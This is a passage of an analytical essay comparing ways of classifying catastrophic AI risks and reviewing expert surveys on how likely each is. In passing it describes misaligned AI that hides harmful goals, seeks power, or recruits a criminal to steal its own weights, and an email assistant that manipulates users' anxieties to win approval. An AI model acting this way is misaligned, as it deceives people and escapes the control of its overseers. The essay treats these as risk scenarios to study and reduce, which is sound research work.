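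Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep a word for catastrophes that the people who switched on the AI did not want, because in his experience newcomers often assume that any warning about AI is about villains. But he agreed with Krueger that the two categories leave something out. If two countries each told their AI to win a war and everyone died in the crossfire, both AIs would have obeyed, and neither country need have set out to do evil. Preventing such a catastrophe would require changing the incentives between the two countries.

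Rob Bensinger raised the case of someone who tries to become a dictator but can't control his AI. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because what a person wanted an AI to do doesn't matter if he is completely unable to make it do that. This is a sensible description of how the disaster unfolds but a poor guide to prevention, because fixing only the AI's goals would have let the man become a dictator.

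In a discussion with Clarke, Krueger suggested borrowing a scale from the law. Suppose a company releases a model that shuts down hospitals:

- It acted with intent if it wanted the hospitals to close.
- It acted with oblique intent if it knew they would close but released the model for some other reason.
- It was reckless if it knew they might close.
- It was negligent if it didn't know but should have.
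- It was an accident if nobody could have expected the company to know.

Krueger's selfish developers are mostly reckless on this scale, which measures blame. Blaming individuals can also be part of a structural remedy if they know in advance that they will be blamed. For example, a law that reliably punished recklessness would change the incentives of every developer at once.

In their essay on structural risk, Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a way of looking at any risk. If researchers publish a language model because their careers depend on publications, and somebody uses it to spread lies on a huge scale, the harm involves misuse but also has a structural cause. Krueger recommends their essay but says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, a proportion that makes little sense on their view. His claim is easier to defend if it means that better incentives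 would prevent most of the risk.

Clarke later concluded that dividing risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks was unnecessary and confusing. He now prefers to remember that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or bad incentives, often all three at once. That is good advice for someone studying a single disaster, but a government dividing a budget among different kinds of work still needs some categories.

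### Different questions, different categories

Hendrycks and colleagues classify risks by their immediate source into malicious use (intentional), AI races (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). Their AI race category covers military competition, companies replacing their workers with AI, and natural selection among AI systems. It therefore combines the races and the value erosion that the three-way division separates.

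Critch and Russell classify risks by who is accountable and what they intended. They model their scheme on the fault trees that engineers use to check that they have thought of every possible failure. A series of yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators leads to one of six types:

- If no single group is mainly accountable for creating the AI, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
- If a group is accountable but did not expect a major effect on society, the harm is "bigger than expected". For example, a company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the text leaks.
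- If the group expected a major effect but no substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected". An email assistant might learn that users approve of its advice more when it makes them nervous about offending people, and gradually make a whole society distrustful.
- If the group foresaw the risk but did not intend harm, the type is wilful indifference.
- If the group intended harm, the type is state weaponisation when its members act for a government, and criminal weaponisation when they do not.

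The tree covers every case, but some of its labels fit badly. Several leading AI companies say publicly that their models could pose catastrophic risks. If one of those models caused a catastrophe, the company would fall under wilful indifference even if it had spent billions on safety, because the tree has no separate branch for a developer that foresaw a danger, tried hard to prevent it and failed.

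Shah and colleagues group risks by the defences they require. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary. Structural risks involve many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Their plan leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own approach, often with new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. Leaving them out makes sense for a company, but a government would need to divide structural risks further.

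Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes risks by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her distinction connects everyday worries about AI with existential risk, which researchers often treat separately. But her definition of an accumulative catastrophe requires a final collapse. People might instead stay rich and comfortable while permanently losing their say in the future, and that outcome would not clearly fit either type.

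Chin doubts that fixed categories can capture such varied risks, and describes each risk along seven dimensions instead:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or unintended harm |
| Competency | An AI that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Harm from people, from AI or from both together |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting |
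| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or feedback and cascading failures |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to outsiders |
| Order | A direct effect, or a later consequence such as unrest after mass unemployment |

Chin suggests measures for each answer. For deliberate harm, he recommends identity checks on customers, and for harm from several interacting agents, a map of how they interact. An analyst can combine these measures, so a mixed case need not fit a single category. But the seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, far too many for most people to plan around, and scoring a risk on each dimension still takes judgment. For example, Chin describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk whose reach is mostly limited to those directly involved, but most victims of an engineered plague would have had nothing to do with the attack.

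Clarke's classification starts with the role AI plays. A misaligned AI might seek power and cause a catastrophe itself. AI in general, including AI that people control, might also make another source of catastrophe worse, or strengthen a risk factor such as conflict or the spread of unreliable information. Clarke also lists conflicts between powerful AI systems that could cause enormous suffering. Whatever its cause, a war counts as a source of catastrophe if it leads to extinction or permanent collapse, and otherwise as a risk factor.

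One of the shorter schemes in Chin's survey divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed to this scheme for policymakers, and they acknowledge that its categories overlap and leave things out. They class loss of control over AI as a malfunction, and disrupted labour markets and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead classes loss of control as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Officials who agree that they must reduce "systemic risk" may therefore have different dangers in mind.

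### Four cases under six schemes

The table shows how the main schemes classify four cases. In the first, an AI hides a harmful goal. In the second, a state attacks because it fears that its rival's AI will soon disarm it. In the third, firms gradually replace people until people have little influence left. In the fourth, a terrorist uses a commercial AI to plan an attack.

| Scheme | Hidden harmful goal | Pre-emptive strike | Slow displacement | Terrorist attack |
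|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way division | Goal-specification failure | Races and first strikes | Value erosion | No category |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI | AI race | AI race | Malicious use |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | State weaponisation, or diffusion of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Criminal weaponisation, or wilful indifference |
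| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Structural risk | Structural risk | Misuse |
| Kasirzadeh | Decisive | Depends on what led up to it | Accumulative, if it ends in collapse | Depends on how fragile society already is |
| Clarke | Misaligned power-seeking AI | Dangerous technology, or a risk factor | Value erosion | Dangerous technology |

The classifications agree most about the hidden goal, and most of them distinguish an AI that turns against people from people who use AI against each other. They disagree more about whether to separate the strike from the slow displacement. Hendrycks et al. and Shah et al. each put both in a single category, while Clarke and the three-way division keep them apart.

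The terrorist case fits two of Critch and Russell's types because their questions concern an AI's creators. If the terrorist modified the model enough to count as one of its creators, the case is criminal weaponisation. If he used it as sold, the creators are the company that built it, and its intentions determine the type. If the company had foreseen no substantial risk, the same attack would fall under a third type, "worse than expected".

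The strike is also hard to classify because a single event and the risk of all events like it can belong in different categories. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait. Shah and colleagues call a harm structural only if changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented it. By that definition, a nuclear war that began on the submarine would not have been structural, because one man's behaviour did prevent it. But the danger of such a launch, over many crises and many submarines, clearly was structural. An analyst has to choose which to classify, and for prevention the overall risk is usually more useful.

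### What makes a classification good?

A classification that covers every risk is easy to make but may not be informative. Critch and Russell point out that anyone could divide all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their own first type is partly meant to catch risks that the other types miss, so it holds very different cases. It includes both the flash crash and a story in which employers and police use the same program to predict who will be arrested. People the program marks as risky can't find work, some of them steal, and their arrests seem to confirm the predictions. Circuit breakers on a stock exchange, a remedy for flash crashes, wouldn't help these people. Completeness is most useful as a check on a list that already looks finished, to find missing cases like the developer who seizes power.

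Overlapping categories are a much bigger problem for people counting risks than for people choosing defences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated different risks, used 24 categories meant to cover everything without overlapping. If two had overlapped, the experts might have counted the same disaster twice. Shah and colleagues, who are concerned with defences, imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They would use the defences against both misalignment and misuse, though they accept that some combinations may need defences of their own.

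Overlap is also a poor reason to merge categories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competition can have different causes and call for different safeguards. Their potential to interact does not justify combining them in a single equation for all AI risk.

For most purposes, the best reason to separate two risks is that they require different people to take different actions. By this standard, the division is right to distinguish races from value erosion, because a few governments can negotiate with each other in a way that a million companies can't. Its omission of misuse is a more serious fault than any of its overlaps, because a planner who relied on it might fund alignment research without noticing that some of the results would also help terrorists.

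The right level of detail depends on who is planning. The difference between a terrorist and a dictator matters to a legislature, which can set legal limits on a president's powers but can't expect a terrorist to obey the law. The difference between a chemical and a biological attack matters to a hospital, which has to prepare for poisoning in one case and contagion in the other. It matters less to an AI company deciding who may use its model, because the company would want to keep out both kinds of attacker.

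## How likely do researchers think each mechanism is?

Many researchers have estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but few have said how that chance divides among the possible causes. The most direct attempt to find out dates from 2020. Later surveys are larger but ask different questions, and the main ones don't directly ask how likely value erosion is.

### A survey of specialists in 2020

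In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the respondents divided their probability among five scenarios and "other".

| Scenario | What happens | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Harmful goals |
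| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically | Harmful goals |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue what people can measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Harmful goals, with some value erosion |
| War | People fight a catastrophic war that developments in AI made possible | Races and first strikes |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | None |

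The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Most of the researchers thought some of the five were noticeably more likely than others, even though the medians are similar. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Medians can hide this kind of disagreement. If three people each put 80% on a different scenario and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%.

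Most respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds of a fair die).

The three scenarios about AIs with harmful goals received a median total of 50%. This is the closest figure to an estimate for goal-specification failure, but it includes the scenario of easily measured goals, in which competition also plays a part. The war scenario covers only part of the arms race mechanism, because a hostile AI released hastily during a race would count under "superintelligence".

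The survey had no separate option for value erosion. A respondent who expected obedient AI to leave people powerless could choose "other" or interpret the scenario about easily measured goals broadly enough to include this outcome. The 20% for "other" is not an estimate of value erosion, because some respondents who explained that choice described variations on the listed scenarios.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post that draws on the unpublished full results, reports that researchers tended to worry slightly more about the scenarios closest to their own work. Policy researchers gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to faulty goals. They may know their own subjects better, or may have chosen those subjects because they were already worried about them.

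### What a conditional probability leaves out

These figures are conditional probabilities, so they describe how likely each cause would be if a catastrophe had happened. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same researchers' estimates of the overall risk of catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. A researcher who gives war 12% of the total would put the chance of such a war at about 1 in 8,000 if she thinks the overall risk is 0.1%, or at 6% if she thinks it is 50%.

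A scenario's share can also fall without the scenario becoming less plausible. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Some may have found flaws in the argument for it, while others may have decided that a different catastrophe would probably come first.

A slow mechanism is less likely to occur if a faster one could happen first. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a misaligned AI takes over by 2050 and, if it doesn't, a 40% chance that value erosion permanently deprives people of influence by 2100. The overall chance of value erosion is then 24%, because it can happen only if there is no takeover, so it accounts for 37.5% of the total risk and takeover for 62.5%. Preventing the takeover would raise the chance of value erosion to 40%, the same as the chance of takeover in this example.

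### What machine-learning researchers think

The respondents in 2020 had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of a much broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, but the results of that round were still unpublished in late October 2025.

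About half of the researchers rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was highest for these five:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
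- worsening economic inequality (71%)

None of the five scenarios is about an AI with harmful goals. But a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons. A researcher might be certain that deepfakes will spread and think an AI takeover has a 5% chance, yet still consider the takeover the more important problem.

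Other answers suggest that the researchers took faulty goals seriously but doubted one step in the argument, that AI systems would seek power. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's case that advanced AI will do what people ask for rather than what they want, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI. But when Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, the researchers rated "take actions to attain power" least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

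The survey also came close to measuring how much of the danger researchers attributed to losing control of AI. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The difference would be the share for all other causes, including war and value erosion.

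The median was 5% for any cause and 10% for loss of control, so subtracting the second from the first gives minus 5 percentage points. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, have the same problem, as did the medians and means in the 2022 survey. The answers therefore can't be used to divide the risk between loss of control and everything else. Naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, which could explain the higher figures for loss of control.

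### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They gave one estimate assuming that governments and companies continued as before, and another assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average answers for five of the risks.

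| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are high partly because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year could lose that much if they were out of work for a year, even in a future where most people flourished. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same period.

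Readers also can't use the table to rank the mechanisms. The definition given to the experts describes competition as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so the same disaster could count under competition, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The differences between the rows are also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals are 12.0% to 21.6% for competition and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities.

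The last column shows that the experts expected precautions to more than halve the danger from competition. However, each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be, and someone who pictured a working treaty would expect a bigger improvement than someone who pictured a few voluntary promises.

In February 2026, organisers of a meeting for people who work on existential risk surveyed the attendees. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers asked which risks their community should devote more or fewer resources to, but not which scenario was most likely.

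Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeovers by misaligned AI. The answers don't show which kind of takeover they thought more likely, because a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think that work on it already received enough of the community's money.

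### Estimates of value erosion

Two of the 24 risks in the Delphi study resemble value erosion: the loss of human agency as people delegate important decisions to AI, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. One participant explained a 10% estimate for the loss of agency by citing gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values, which cheap precautions seldom address.

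Neither category requires competition as the cause, though. A person who lets a chatbot run her life for convenience has lost some agency without any pressure from rivals. Five years is also a very short time to observe a process that could take decades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that experts may find it easier to picture catastrophe from an attack than from gradual social change.

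The broader questions about "permanent disempowerment" could include value erosion, but people interpret the phrase differently. In the February 2026 survey, one respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Their percentages measure different things, so the average is not an estimate of either.

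A better question would describe the mechanism as well as the outcome. Researchers could ask how likely it is that, by 2100, people will have permanently lost most of their influence because competition favoured those who gave it up, even though AI systems mostly did what their owners wanted and nobody won a war or seized power. They would also need to ask whether respondents thought that outcome was bad.

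### How far to trust the answers

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the one about AI advances, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to differences between the groups and to the fact that the audience chose to attend, though the wording and date of the questions also differed.

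Surveys of specialists have the same weakness. A critic of the February 2026 survey objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them reading that emphasised the danger of human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which papers were prominent, and that many people had probably already formed their opinions. Even if the organiser is right, the respondents were people who already thought existential risk was worth their time.

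Grace and colleagues invited a broad sample of AI researchers to their 2023 survey, but only 15% took part. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract worried people, and found no sign of a large bias. But researchers who know how to build AI may not know the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. It also noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

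Small changes in how a question is worded can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody knows by how much.

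Reports of surveys can also misstate what the results mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

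Nobody has a track record on these questions. AI Impacts knows of no group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores shorter-term forecasts, but someone who correctly predicts next year's AI test scores may have no special insight into wars or the loss of human influence.

The Delphi estimates will be easier to check because they run only to 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be only a 15% chance of avoiding all 18. Five years without any such catastrophe would suggest that the experts were too pessimistic. But that evidence would be weaker than the 15% figure implies, because the risks are probably linked and governments may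 take precautions in the meantime.

### What the disagreement supports

The answers are good evidence that experts don't agree on the main danger. In 2020, even specialists who had read the same literature and often worked together disagreed about which scenario was most likely. Their disagreement doesn't show that the scenarios are equally likely, because one group may be right and the others badly wrong.

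Averaging the answers may not help much. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. This works when some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. If a question's wording pushes everyone in the same direction, asking more people only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

Averaging estimates can also lead to a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose one adviser puts 80% of the risk on faulty goals and 10% on war, while another reverses the figures. The average is 45% for each, which neither believes. A funder could look for work that both advisers would support instead of splitting its budget to match the average. One example is a verified agreement that gives developers more time for testing and makes surprise attacks less likely. The funder could also pay for research into the assumptions the advisers disagree about.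 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett recommended examining the individual scenarios in more detail, though they accepted that the disagreement might be hard to resolve.
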